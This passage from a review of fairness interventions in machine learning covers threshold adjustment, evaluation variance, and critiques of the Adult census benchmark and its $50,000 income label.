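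| Group | Feature | Share of people | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 37% | 97% |
| A | No | 13% | 69% |
| B | Yes | 13% | 31% |
| B | No | 37% | 3% |

A classifier trained only to output the most likely label accepts all of group A and rejects all of group B. It is right 90% of the time but violates equalized odds by 100 percentage points, the maximum. Its labels contain no information beyond group membership, so postprocessing them can equalise the rates only by giving everyone the same chance of acceptance, which is right only half the time. Yet a classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds with an accuracy of 80%.

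The failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities. With a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the company would accept exactly the people whose feature is "yes" and reach the same 80% accuracy. The counterexample therefore shows why the scores should be kept until the decisions have been adjusted.

Another example from Woodworth and colleagues is harder to work around. Suppose the model may use only one of two inputs. Ordinary training picks group membership, the better predictor, and gives everyone in group A a score of 90% and everyone in group B a score of 10%. No threshold can separate people with the same score, so postprocessing can again do no better than a coin toss. A method that took fairness into account during training would have picked the other input. Something like this could happen to an organisation that has to use a very simple model, such as a scorecard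 with a handful of questions.

Cruz and Hardt saw no such case among their models, as the theory would predict for large tabular datasets and gradient boosting, which can use all the features and probably produces scores close to ideal. They acknowledge that scores may be further from ideal on smaller datasets. Xian and Zhao cite a proof that postprocessing matches in-processing under a weaker condition, which is that the scores are multicalibrated. This roughly means that the scores agree with the actual rates both overall and within many overlapping subgroups.

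Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the approaches by applying a fairness constraint during training and then correcting the model on separate data. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) ran a small test of a combination on income records and results from ENEM, a Brazilian school examination. It trained a model until its fairness gap fell below a set level, then postprocessed it. The combination was sometimes slightly better than either method alone, but its results generally fell between theirs.

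### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Large neural networks for images and text often make no errors on their training data, which creates a problem for in-processing. A model with no errors has equal error rates in every group, so it trivially meets an equal opportunity or equalized odds constraint on the training data, but the gap between groups reappears on new data.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, show that the same thing can happen with tabular data. They trained a decision tree on Adult with a fairness constraint and default settings. It had 100% accuracy and no equal opportunity difference on the training data, but a difference of 8.8 points on the test set. OxonFair, their toolkit for setting group thresholds on held-out data, reduced the test difference to 1.1 points with the same test accuracy of 81%.

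They also tested the toolkit on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network predicted features such as hair colour, and a second output estimated the person's gender, so the system didn't need gender as an input. The table gives averages for two difficult sets of features: those that look different in men and women, and those that labellers marked inconsistently. "Gap" is the equal opportunity difference in points.

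| Method | Gender-dependent: accuracy | Gender-dependent: gap | Inconsistent labels: accuracy | Inconsistent labels: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86.7% | 26.4 | 83.0% | 21.9 |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 | 82.5% | 29.1 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 86.6% | 21.9 | 83.1% | 25.3 |
| Domain-independent training | 85.6% | 6.5 | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| Group thresholds (OxonFair) | 85.8% | 3.9 | 82.1% | 2.4 |

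Adjusting thresholds left by far the smallest gaps and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the gender-dependent features, it dominated domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final layer. The other comparisons in the table are between methods at very different relaxation levels, so they don't show which method would be more accurate at the same gap.

The results on text were less convincing. On Twitter posts labelled for hate speech, Delaney and colleagues set thresholds that kept the equal opportunity difference between men and women under 5 points on the validation set. When they maximised accuracy, the difference on the test set was 8.5 points. This missed the target but was much better than the original model's 21.4 points and the 13.2 points achieved with a training penalty aimed at the same measure. Using people's recorded gender instead of an estimate did not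 reliably improve the results. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the main limit was the small number of positive examples.

### Small groups and reused training data

To set thresholds, a developer has to estimate error rates separately for each group, and these estimates are poor for small groups. In an extreme example from Woodworth and colleagues, one group has two positives and another has three. Without randomized decisions, the true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates are equal only if the model finds all the positives or none. Even when a larger sample allows an exact match, the rates in the whole population will almost certainly differ. Requiring equal rates on a sample therefore reduces accuracy without making the rates equal in use.

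Narla's tests show both this problem and the danger of reusing training data. Narla applied one postprocessing tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to student grades. Among the 14 combinations of model and evaluation that began with a demographic parity difference above 20 points, postprocessing reduced the difference in 9. Four of the five exceptions came from COMPAS and census income data, where the measure compares the most and least favoured of several racial groups. The COMPAS test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, postprocessing reduced the difference in all four cases.

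The remaining exception was a random forest that predicted students' grades. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records that trained the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. With these thresholds, the difference rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but with thresholds set on held-out records, it fell to 0.7. A researcher who used the tool in the original way would have concluded that postprocessing makes this model less fair, and any intervention would have looked good by comparison. A fair test of threshold adjustment therefore requires setting the thresholds on separate data, as Cruz and Hardt did.

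Holding out data, however, leaves fewer records for training. For the other base models that Narla checked this way, the improvements were smaller with thresholds chosen on held-out data than with the original ones. When data is scarce, a method that needs no separate validation set has an advantage, and a comparison should give every method the same total number of records.

### Thresholds without group membership

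Xian and Zhao extend the method to organisations that can't use group membership at decision time, by replacing the group with a probability. Each person's threshold for demographic parity is an average of the group thresholds, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each group:

threshold for a person = sum over groups a of P(S = a | features) × threshold for a

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. In the earlier example of two qualifications whose holders are 90% and 60% men, weighting the thresholds by the probability of each gender would give applicants thresholds of 0.58 and 0.52. Using the most likely gender instead would give them all the men's threshold of 0.6.

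This works only if the estimated probabilities are good. Xian and Zhao prove that the gap can exceed the permitted level by as much as the error in the group predictor, suitably measured, and that a multicalibrated group predictor is enough to guarantee fairness. In their experiments, the method outperformed other postprocessing and in-processing methods when the permitted gap was small. For an organisation that can't use group membership, the method is a more suitable baseline than ordinary group thresholds.

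## Whether the baseline is unfair, and how much is chance

An intervention can reduce a gap only if the original model has one. Researchers usually measure this gap once, using a model trained on one sample of people and tested on another, and different samples would have given a different figure. They usually treat the figure as a property of the data or the algorithm, but if the gap is largely due to chance, it may disappear when someone retrains the original model without any intervention.

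### Where the variation comes from

Researchers divide their records at random into a training set and a test set. A different training set produces a different model, and even the same model can get different results on another test set. Many algorithms also use random numbers during training. A random forest, for example, picks records and features at random for each of its trees.

The test set alone can matter a great deal. The hypothetical company's equal opportunity difference of 16.7 points rests on 180 suitable applicants from group A and 40 from group B. Even if the model never changes, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) is

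√[TPR of A × (1 − TPR of A) / 180 + TPR of B × (1 − TPR of B) / 40] = √[0.667 × 0.333 / 180 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40] = 8.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from just below 0 to about 34 points. The company therefore can't quite rule out that its model treats suitable applicants from both groups alike. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Doubling the number of suitable applicants from group A would lower the standard error only to 8.3 points, while doubling the number from group B would lower it to 6.6. The demographic parity difference of 20 points is much more certain, with an interval from about 16 to 24, because it uses all 1,000 applicants.

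The measured gap can be almost meaningless when groups are very small. For example, Narla's COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The original gradient boosting model had a demographic parity difference of 85.7 points, or six-sevenths. Leaving out those eight people reduced it to 36.1 points and reduced the equalized odds difference from 100 points to 29.6. Threshold adjustment appeared to lower the demographic parity difference from six-sevenths to four-sevenths, but the whole improvement could come from changed predictions for two of the seven Asian defendants.

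Researchers can make the random numbers repeatable by fixing a seed, the starting value from which the software generates them. But an intervention may need its own seed. Narla fixed the seed for all three base models and still got different results from otherwise identical runs of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. The tool randomizes some decisions when it makes predictions, and Narla had not set the seed for that step. After Narla set it in all 22 places where the code made these predictions, two consecutive full runs gave identical results. A repeatable result may still not be typical, because a fixed seed picks only one of the many outcomes that the same procedure could have produced.

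### How often researchers repeat their experiments

*A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2019) compared interventions on several benchmark datasets. This early study found, as Narla summarizes it, that the results were sensitive to how the data was split into training and test sets. An intervention that looks better than the original model on one split may therefore look worse on another, even with the same data and settings.

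Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge this risk. Of the 324 publications with experiments in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 232 describe how they split the data, but only 143 state how many runs they made on different splits. Of these, 54 repeated the experiment 10 times and 42 repeated it 5 times. For the other 181 publications, a reader can't tell whether the results come from one split or many.

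Five or ten runs may be too few when the effect is small. If a gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for its average is about ±6 points after 5 runs, ±3.6 after 10 and ±1.4 after 50, the number Chen and colleagues used. These figures assume independent runs, but repeated splits of one dataset reuse the same people, so the uncertainty about new people is larger.

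### Measuring how arbitrary a prediction is

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how much of the unfairness on standard datasets comes from this kind of variation. They split each dataset into a training set and a test set in 10 different ways, or 5 for the larger datasets. For each split, they drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training set at random with replacement, so some records appear several times in a sample and others not at all. They trained one model on each sample and applied all 101 to the same test set. They kept the hyperparameters fixed so that the models would differ mainly because of their training data. None of the models used the protected attribute as an input, so by the usual terminology the baseline was suppression.

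For each person in the test set, they calculated the self-consistency of the predictions:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)]

Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that predict each label. The result is the probability that two models picked at random agree about the person. For example, if 81 of the 101 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 20 predict that he won't, self-consistency is

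1 − 2 × 20 × 81 / (101 × 100) = 0.68

Self-consistency is 1 if all 101 models agree and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. The formula doesn't use the true label, so models that all make the same mistake also score 1.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the choice of training sample effectively decided whether the model predicted they would reoffend. The pattern was almost identical for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were noticeably less stable for men than for women.

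Cooper and colleagues then combined the models in two ways. In simple ensembling, the 101 models vote. The system gives the majority's answer if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 models to agree, and abstains otherwise. In super-ensembling, each of the 101 voters is a group of models that decides by majority vote. On COMPAS and Adult, each group contained 51 models, for a total of 5,151. These groups are more stable than single models, so they agree more often and the system abstains less.

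### The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair

The table gives the main results for the two datasets, with gaps in percentage points. On COMPAS, a positive is a prediction that the person will reoffend, so the harmful error is a false positive. On Adult, the harmful error is a false negative, which predicts a low income for someone who has a high one.

| | Single models | Simple ensemble | Super-ensemble |
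|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression: false positive gap | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS: defendants without a prediction | None | About 23% | About 4% |
| Adult, random forests: false negative gap | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Adult: women without a prediction | None | 11% | 2% |
| Adult: men without a prediction | None | 28% | 5% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude from these and similar results on credit, census and mortgage data that most benchmarks are close to fair before anybody applies an intervention. They name Adult as one of two exceptions. The other appears to be a census task that predicts whether people in California have a job, where the false positive gap between women and men was 8.1 points under logistic regression. They accept that reliable violations of fairness criteria would be a serious concern, but they object to papers that infer such violations from a handful of models.

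Their individual models show why that is risky. Two of the 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS had nearly the same overall error, 36.9% and 36.0%. One wrongly flagged 20.1% of all non-white defendants and 10.1% of all white ones. The other, trained and tested on a different split, wrongly flagged 17.4% of all non-white defendants and 21.2% of all white ones. A researcher could therefore start from a model biased against either group. These are extreme cases, though. When Cooper and colleagues trained 100,100 logistic regression models on the same data, the false positive gaps went in both directions but more often disadvantaged non-white defendants.

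German Credit gives even less stable results. After Cooper and colleagues removed records that didn't clearly identify a person's sex, 690 remained. They trained more than a million random forests on 1,000 splits. On average, the models wrongly rated 18.3% of women and 17.1% of men as good credit risks. That difference is only 1.2 points, but the figure for women had a standard deviation of 7.2 points across splits, compared with 2.9 for men. A single split could easily show a gap of several points in either direction.

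### What the error figures measure

The claim depends on figures that are smaller than ordinary error rates. For single logistic regression models on COMPAS, the figures for non-white defendants are 14.7% for false positives and 18.3% for false negatives, which add up to the group's overall error of 33.0%. Ordinary rates would add up to more, because each is a share of only part of the group. The paper defines the rates in the ordinary way, but its tables appear to give errors as a share of everyone in the group.

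The tables also give selection rates, from which we can calculate the ordinary rates. The models flagged 45.3% of non-white defendants, and 14.7% of the group were false positives, so 30.6% were true positives. Another 18.3% were false negatives, so 48.9% of the group reoffended and 51.1% did not. The false positive rate is 14.7 / 51.1 = 28.8%. The same calculation gives 20.6% for white defendants, so the gap is about 8 points instead of 2.1.

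The next table shows the same calculation for single logistic regression models on six tasks. All figures are gaps in percentage points, and the recovered ones are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

| Task and groups | False positives, as reported | False positive rate, recovered | False negatives, as reported | False negative rate, recovered | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
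| COMPAS, race | 2.1 | 8 | 2.4 | 16 | 14.5 |
| Adult, sex | 4.7 | 8 | 6.7 | 10 | 18.3 |
| Employment in California, sex | 8.1 | 11 | 3.1 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Mortgages in Texas, ethnicity | 0.6 | 11 | 4.0 | 7 | 13.3 |
| Mortgages in New York, sex | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Credit card default in Taiwan, sex | 0.7 | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.5 |

Some benchmarks are still close to fair by this measure. In the Taiwanese credit data, the gap between women and men is so small that an intervention has almost nothing to reduce, and a paper that reports a large improvement there probably started from an unusual model. But COMPAS no longer looks fair, because the models missed about 53% of the white defendants who reoffended and 37% of the non-white ones. Ensembling did not remove the difference, and the false positive gap was about 9 points under the simple ensemble and 7 under the super-ensemble. The gap between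 Hispanic and other mortgage applicants in Texas is also too large to dismiss, and with 576,978 records in that dataset, chance is unlikely to explain it.

On Adult, the correction reverses the direction of the gap. The random forests' false negatives made up 11.6% of all men and 5.3% of all women. But only about 11% of the women in the data have high incomes, so few of them can be false negatives. Among people with high incomes, the models missed about 47% of the women and 37% of the men. This 10-point gap stayed about the same under the super-ensemble and grew to 17 points under the simple ensemble, even though the reported gap fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points.

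### Demographic parity, abstention and averaging

Even exactly equal error rates would not guarantee demographic parity. In the COMPAS results for logistic regression, the difference in selection rates was 14.5 points for single models, 18.7 for the simple ensemble and 15.6 for the super-ensemble. With random forests on Adult, it was 20.0, 17.1 and 19.0. These gaps partly reflect different shares of positives in the two groups, so whether they are unfair depends on the fairness criterion. But a method designed for demographic parity has a real gap to reduce on both datasets.

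Reducing the variation can widen this gap. With random forests on COMPAS, the gap rose from 13.0 points for single models to 18.6 for the super-ensemble, which abstained for only about 11% of defendants. This is likely because unstable predictions act somewhat like random replacement, which shrinks any difference in selection rates. Averaging removes some of that noise and restores the difference. A single unstable model may therefore look fair partly because it is inaccurate.

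Abstention makes the results harder to interpret because it changes who gets a score. The people left out are the hard cases. On Adult the error rate among them was close to 40% under the simple ensemble, compared with 8% among the people it did score and 17% for single models. On COMPAS the simple ensemble of decision trees made no prediction for more than 60% of defendants. An organisation would still have to decide about these people in some other way, and the gap across everyone depends on how it does so:

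overall selection rate = share scored × selection rate among those scored + share not scored × selection rate among the rest

For the simple ensemble of random forests on Adult, the difference between men and women would be about 11 points if reviewers gave everybody without a score the unfavourable decision, and about 29 points if they gave all of them the favourable one. The second difference is larger because the ensemble abstained for more than twice as large a share of men as of women. Cooper and colleagues argue that uneven abstention may still be better than making more arbitrary predictions about one group. That is reasonable, but a gap measured only among people with scores doesn't describe the whole decision process.

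An average over many models also may not describe the single model that somebody deploys. Suppose one model has a false positive gap of 5 points against group A and another has a gap of 5 points against group B. Their average gap is zero, yet an organisation that uses either model treats the groups differently. The 2.1 points reported for single models on COMPAS is this kind of average, calculated by averaging each group's figure over many models and then subtracting one from the other. It measures how far the training procedure favours one group on average, and Cooper and colleagues point out that no individual model necessarily has that gap.

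The ensembles avoid this objection, since an organisation can deploy one. But an ensemble of 101 models that sometimes declines to answer is a modification of the original model, so its results can't show that the original was fair. They do suggest another simple baseline, a plain ensemble of original models, which should make a prediction for everyone to keep the comparison simple. Voting uses no group information and is a standard way to improve accuracy, so there is little reason to use an intervention that can't beat this ensemble.

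### Intervening where there is little to reduce

If the original gap is already small, an intervention could make it larger. Narla's eight evaluations of threshold adjustment suggest such a pattern. Besides the 9 reductions already mentioned among the 14 cases with large demographic parity differences, there were 3 increases among the 4 cases that started below 5 points. The four near-fair cases come from only two datasets, both of loans:

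| Data | Base model | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, by income | Logistic regression | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Lending Club, by income | Gradient boosting | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Agricultural loans, by type of business | Logistic regression | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Agricultural loans, by type of business | Gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

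This is a very small sample. If the method were equally likely to raise or lower each difference, at least 3 of 4 would rise 31% of the time, and at least 9 of 14 would fall 21% of the time. Even these probabilities assume the cases are independent, which they aren't. Five of the 14 use the same law school records, and the method succeeded in all five. It succeeded in 4 of the 9 cases that used other data, though most of the failures involved the tiny groups described above. Narla also used one seed throughout, so the results don't show how much each difference would change on another split.

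Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. An unusually large measured gap tends to be smaller the next time, and an absolute gap close to zero has little room to fall, so a researcher who selects models with large gaps and then changes them in any way should expect some improvement. Chance could explain the 0.1-point change for logistic regression on Lending Club, but it can't explain the law school results, where the gap fell from 33–35 points to 1–3.

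The increase for agricultural loans has another likely cause. Gradient boosting originally predicted default for only about 2% of businesses, and when a model flags so few, selection rates can't differ by much. After threshold adjustment it predicted default for between 16% and 19% of each type of business, so the rates could differ by more. The ratio of the rates for partnerships and corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04. As with Lending Club, the switch to maximising balanced accuracy may have raised the predicted rates more than the fairness constraint did. The three increases are therefore weak evidence that fairness constraints harm models that are already fair. They better support Narla's practical advice to measure the original gap, on groups large enough to give a reliable figure, before deciding to intervene.

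## The Adult census data and its income threshold

On the Adult data, the size of the gap that an intervention has to reduce depends heavily on the income threshold used to label people. It was set in the 1990s at $50,000 a year, which few women or Black people earned at the time. More than three-quarters of papers on bias mitigation test their methods on this data, so the threshold affects much of the evidence about interventions.

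### Origin and contents

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker took the records from a US government survey and donated them in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online collection of datasets. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), the purpose was to compare learning algorithms on socially relevant data. The dataset covers 48,842 people, with one row each, and has 14 features, including age, sex, race, education, occupation and weekly working hours.

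Adult's documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey and rebuilt the dataset from the original files. To match each Adult column to one of the survey's more than 400 candidate variables, they converted a candidate to Adult's coding. They accepted it only if every Adult row exactly matched a survey record on that variable and all those already matched.

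Thirteen of the 15 columns (14 features and the label) passed this test. Country of origin matched once Russia and Guyana were coded as unknown. The remaining column, "fnlwgt", had no exact match. It is a survey weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample represent the population, so it doesn't describe the person. The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult, probably because Kohavi and Becker had used the missing weight to select records. Its main advantage is that it gives each person's income in dollars, so researchers can change the income threshold.

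Adult's strengths include answers collected by trained interviewers and an original sample that the Census Bureau designed to represent the US population. But Fabris and colleagues also list several faults. About 7% of the rows have missing values, people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and the Bureau capped large capital gains at $99,999 to protect privacy. A "favourable" prediction on Adult doesn't give anyone a job or a loan, and Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived because predicting income from socio-economic features has little social use.

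### How Adult became the standard test

Ding and colleagues know of no earlier fairness paper on Adult than *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, published in 2009. Calders and colleagues, who wrote it, chose Adult partly because it records sex and race. An earlier paper had used German Credit, which is much smaller. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues made Adult more popular by using it to test learned fair representations, a method that became a standard baseline. The toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn later included Adult among their few example datasets.

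Three surveys have counted how often researchers use the most popular datasets. The table gives the number of publications and their share of each survey.

| Dataset | Bias mitigation papers with experiments, to July 2022 | Fairness papers of all kinds, 2014 to June 2021 | Software fairness studies, to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 249 of 324 (77%) | 118 of 558 (21%) | 48 of 95 (51%) |
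| COMPAS | 166 (51%) | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 97 (30%) | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |

The first column comes from Hort and colleagues, the second from Fabris and colleagues, and the third from *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025). The shares in the second column are lower because that survey also covers research on images, text and other subjects for which Adult is unsuitable.

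The papers that Hort and colleagues surveyed use 2.7 datasets on average, and 90% use four or fewer. The most common number of datasets is two, so Adult often supplies half of a paper's evidence. Of the 81 real datasets in the survey, 48 appear in only one paper. Fabris and colleagues suggest that early, influential papers made a few datasets famous, giving later researchers an incentive to use them too.

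Adult is still commonly used. *FairRF* (2026), which searches for model settings that balance fairness and performance, includes it among five datasets. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses it to test a theory of how different fairness measures are related. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used it alongside newer census data in their study of artificial records.

### Language models and conventional methods on Adult

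Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Adult in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* to compare conventional fairness interventions with ones that use a large language model. They also used COMPAS and a set of credit card records, with two protected attributes for each dataset, which made six tasks. They wrote each person's record as text and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict the label.

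In the untreated version of this approach, the model received only the task and the record. In the eight interventions, it also received 16 labelled examples, which were chosen or labelled differently in each. One intervention took half of the examples from each group, with equal numbers of both labels. Another deliberately reversed the labels of some examples. The comparison also covered eight conventional interventions, including adversarial training, MAAT, MirrorFair and Correlation Tuning, each with four base models. The results are averages over three random splits of the data.

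Across the six tasks, the conventional interventions had demographic parity differences 48% smaller on average and equal opportunity differences 60% smaller. Their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. The results for Adult with sex as the protected attribute look rather different.

| Method on Adult | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
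| Conventional models, no intervention | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Conventional models, average of eight interventions | 83.4% | 10.8 points | 9.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, no intervention | 76.8% | 26.2 points | 17.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight interventions | 78.5% | 15.4 points | 10.3 points |

The conventional interventions barely improved on the original model's equal opportunity difference. Three of the eight made it worse, and adversarial training more than doubled it, to 21.8 points. Their 60% advantage over the language model on this measure depends heavily on one task, COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, where the language model's interventions left an average difference of 49 points. Without that task, the advantage falls to about 35%.

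The accuracy figures are stronger evidence against this use of GPT-4o-mini. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reports that a constant classifier is 75.4% accurate on one version of Adult's test set. GPT-4o-mini without examples was less than two points more accurate, and the version with reversed labels was less accurate, at 70.3%.

Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Developers have released stronger models since then, so this result may not hold for the best current ones.

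Training a language model on the whole training set worked much better than showing it 16 examples. GPT-4o-mini trained this way reached 87.1% accuracy on Adult. When Correlation Tuning had first altered the training data, its equal opportunity difference was 3.1 points. Across all six tasks, the trained language models were significantly better than conventional methods in 9 of 24 performance comparisons but in none of the 18 fairness comparisons. The accuracy comparison on Adult may also favor the language models. None of the four conventional base models was gradient boosting, which reached 86.4% on the reconstructed Adult data. Adult has also been public for 30 years, so a language model may have seen the test records in its original training.

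Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, often on test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues drew test sets of 512 Adult records, some balanced in this way and others random. The average demographic parity difference was 138% larger on the random sets, and the equal opportunity difference was 50% larger. The increase in demographic parity difference is to be expected, because half of each group has a high income in a balanced set. Even a perfect model therefore has no demographic parity difference on a balanced set, though it would have a large one on the real data.

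The second increase is probably due to chance. Equal opportunity compares only people with high incomes, so changing their number should not affect the difference on average. The difference did not rise for sex, and although it rose from 7.6 to 16.2 points for race, a random set of 512 records contains only about a dozen non-white people with high incomes. On the much larger test sets in the main experiment, the same methods had an average difference of 7.0 points for race. The balanced sets therefore hid a real difference in selection rates, but there is little sign that they hid one in true positive rates.

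### What the $50,000 label does

Small samples of Adult contain few non-white people and women with high incomes because the threshold of $50,000 was nearly twice the median US income in 1994, which was $26,000. Ding and colleagues found where $50,000 fell in each group's income distribution and measured the accuracy of a standard logistic regression model.

| Group | Percentile of $50,000 | Accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone | Accuracy of logistic regression |
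|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76th | About 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88th | About 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89th | About 89% | 92.7% |

Machine-learning models are often less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups, but on Adult the reverse is true. The model is 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall, which implies about 81% for men, since women make up about a third of the records. But it has learned little about which women have high incomes. Predicting a low income for everyone would be only about four points less accurate for women, compared with nine points for the whole population.

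The choice of fairness measure therefore determines which group appears to need help. The model is less accurate for men, but Cooper and colleagues showed that models trained on Adult have lower true positive rates for women. An intervention that closed the accuracy gap by making more mistakes about women would look like a success if only that gap were measured.

A high threshold also makes true positive rates harder to estimate. Suppose a test set has 14,000 people, a tenth of them Black, and 12% of those earn more than $50,000. That leaves 168 people for estimating the group's true positive rate. If that rate is 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends 7.6 points in each direction. If only 4% of the group earned more than a higher threshold, 56 people would remain and the margin would be 13 points, which is larger than many differences between interventions.

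### What happens when the threshold moves

To test how much the threshold matters, Ding and colleagues used the incomes in their reconstruction to create datasets with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. Only the labels differed between datasets. For each threshold, they trained a gradient boosting model and applied three interventions designed to achieve demographic parity: learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient reduction and group thresholds. They then repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the goal, leaving out learned fair representations because it does not target that measure.

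Even without an intervention, the model's accuracy and fairness gaps varied substantially with the threshold. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Testing a method only at the usual $50,000 threshold may therefore understate how much accuracy it would lose at a more typical income.

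For demographic parity, part of the reason is mathematical. As with a decision threshold, a perfect model's gap is close to zero if the income threshold is very low or very high, and larger in between. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, a perfect model must also give up more accuracy to close a larger gap.

In Adult, about 11% of women and 30% of men earn more than $50,000. Women are a third of the dataset, so a perfect model would lose at least 6 points of accuracy by closing the 19-point gap in its predictions. If 30% of women and 60% of men earned more than $25,000, a threshold set there would produce a 30-point gap and a minimum loss of 10 points.

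The threshold also changes how fairness measures relate to each other. When exponentiated gradient reduction enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference rose steadily with the threshold. A researcher who enforced one measure and reported the other could find a small side effect at one income level and a large one at another. At the highest thresholds, Ding and colleagues could hardly compare methods on equal opportunity because so few people in the data earned that much.

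Ding and colleagues tuned learned fair representations at a threshold of $50,000 and kept those settings at every other threshold. They also chose the gradient boosting settings because these worked slightly better than the defaults at $50,000. Poor tuning could therefore explain some of the change at other thresholds, though this is less likely for exponentiated gradient reduction, which ran with default settings throughout. The findings concern the size of each method's effect, so they don't establish that a different threshold would change which method is best.

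### New tasks from the American Community Survey

Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, a larger Census Bureau survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year, which must respond by law. Their software package, folktables, downloads the data and prepares five prediction tasks, which Cruz and Hardt later used to test threshold adjustment. The accuracies below are for the whole country in 2018.

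| Task | What the model predicts | Who is included | Constant classifier | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income of at least $100 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | People under 65 with an income below $30,000 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | People aged 18 to 35 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
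| ACSEmployment | Having a job | People aged 16 to 90 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

Some of these tasks are better than others for testing fairness interventions. On ACSMobility, gradient boosting is only 2.1 points more accurate than a constant classifier, so a developer could remove the whole gap between groups by giving everyone the same prediction and lose just 2.1 points of accuracy. That leaves little room for a more sophisticated method to do better. ACSIncome and ACSEmployment leave much more room.

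### Differences between states and years

Each task has 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Ding and colleagues used ACSIncome to test the same three interventions in each state, with race as the protected attribute. Learned fair representations reduced the demographic parity difference by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A paper that used one state could report either figure as the accuracy lost by making a model fairer.

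Part of this variation may again come from the threshold. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), which presents a way to document data preparation, reports that median incomes in 2015, after the same filters as ACSIncome, were $31,100 in Utah, $36,000 in California and $45,000 in Connecticut. The $50,000 threshold is therefore close to the median in Connecticut but well above it in Utah.

When a model trained in one state was used in others, its accuracy and its gap could also rise or fall unpredictably, and a model that met demographic parity in its original state could violate it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues then compared one national model with separate models for each state. In the table, the gap is the national selection rate for white people minus the national rate for Black people.

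| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Separate models improved accuracy by about one point with group thresholds, but they did the same with no intervention, so the gain comes from better base models. In both versions, group thresholds dominated learned fair representations, which lost about three points of accuracy and left most of the gap in place. On Adult, learned fair representations had almost closed the gap between men and women. The settings and the protected attribute differed, but the contrast shows that a good result on Adult does not guarantee one on other data.

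Results were more stable over time. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but its demographic parity difference stayed almost constant, with or without an intervention. These results cover only four years.

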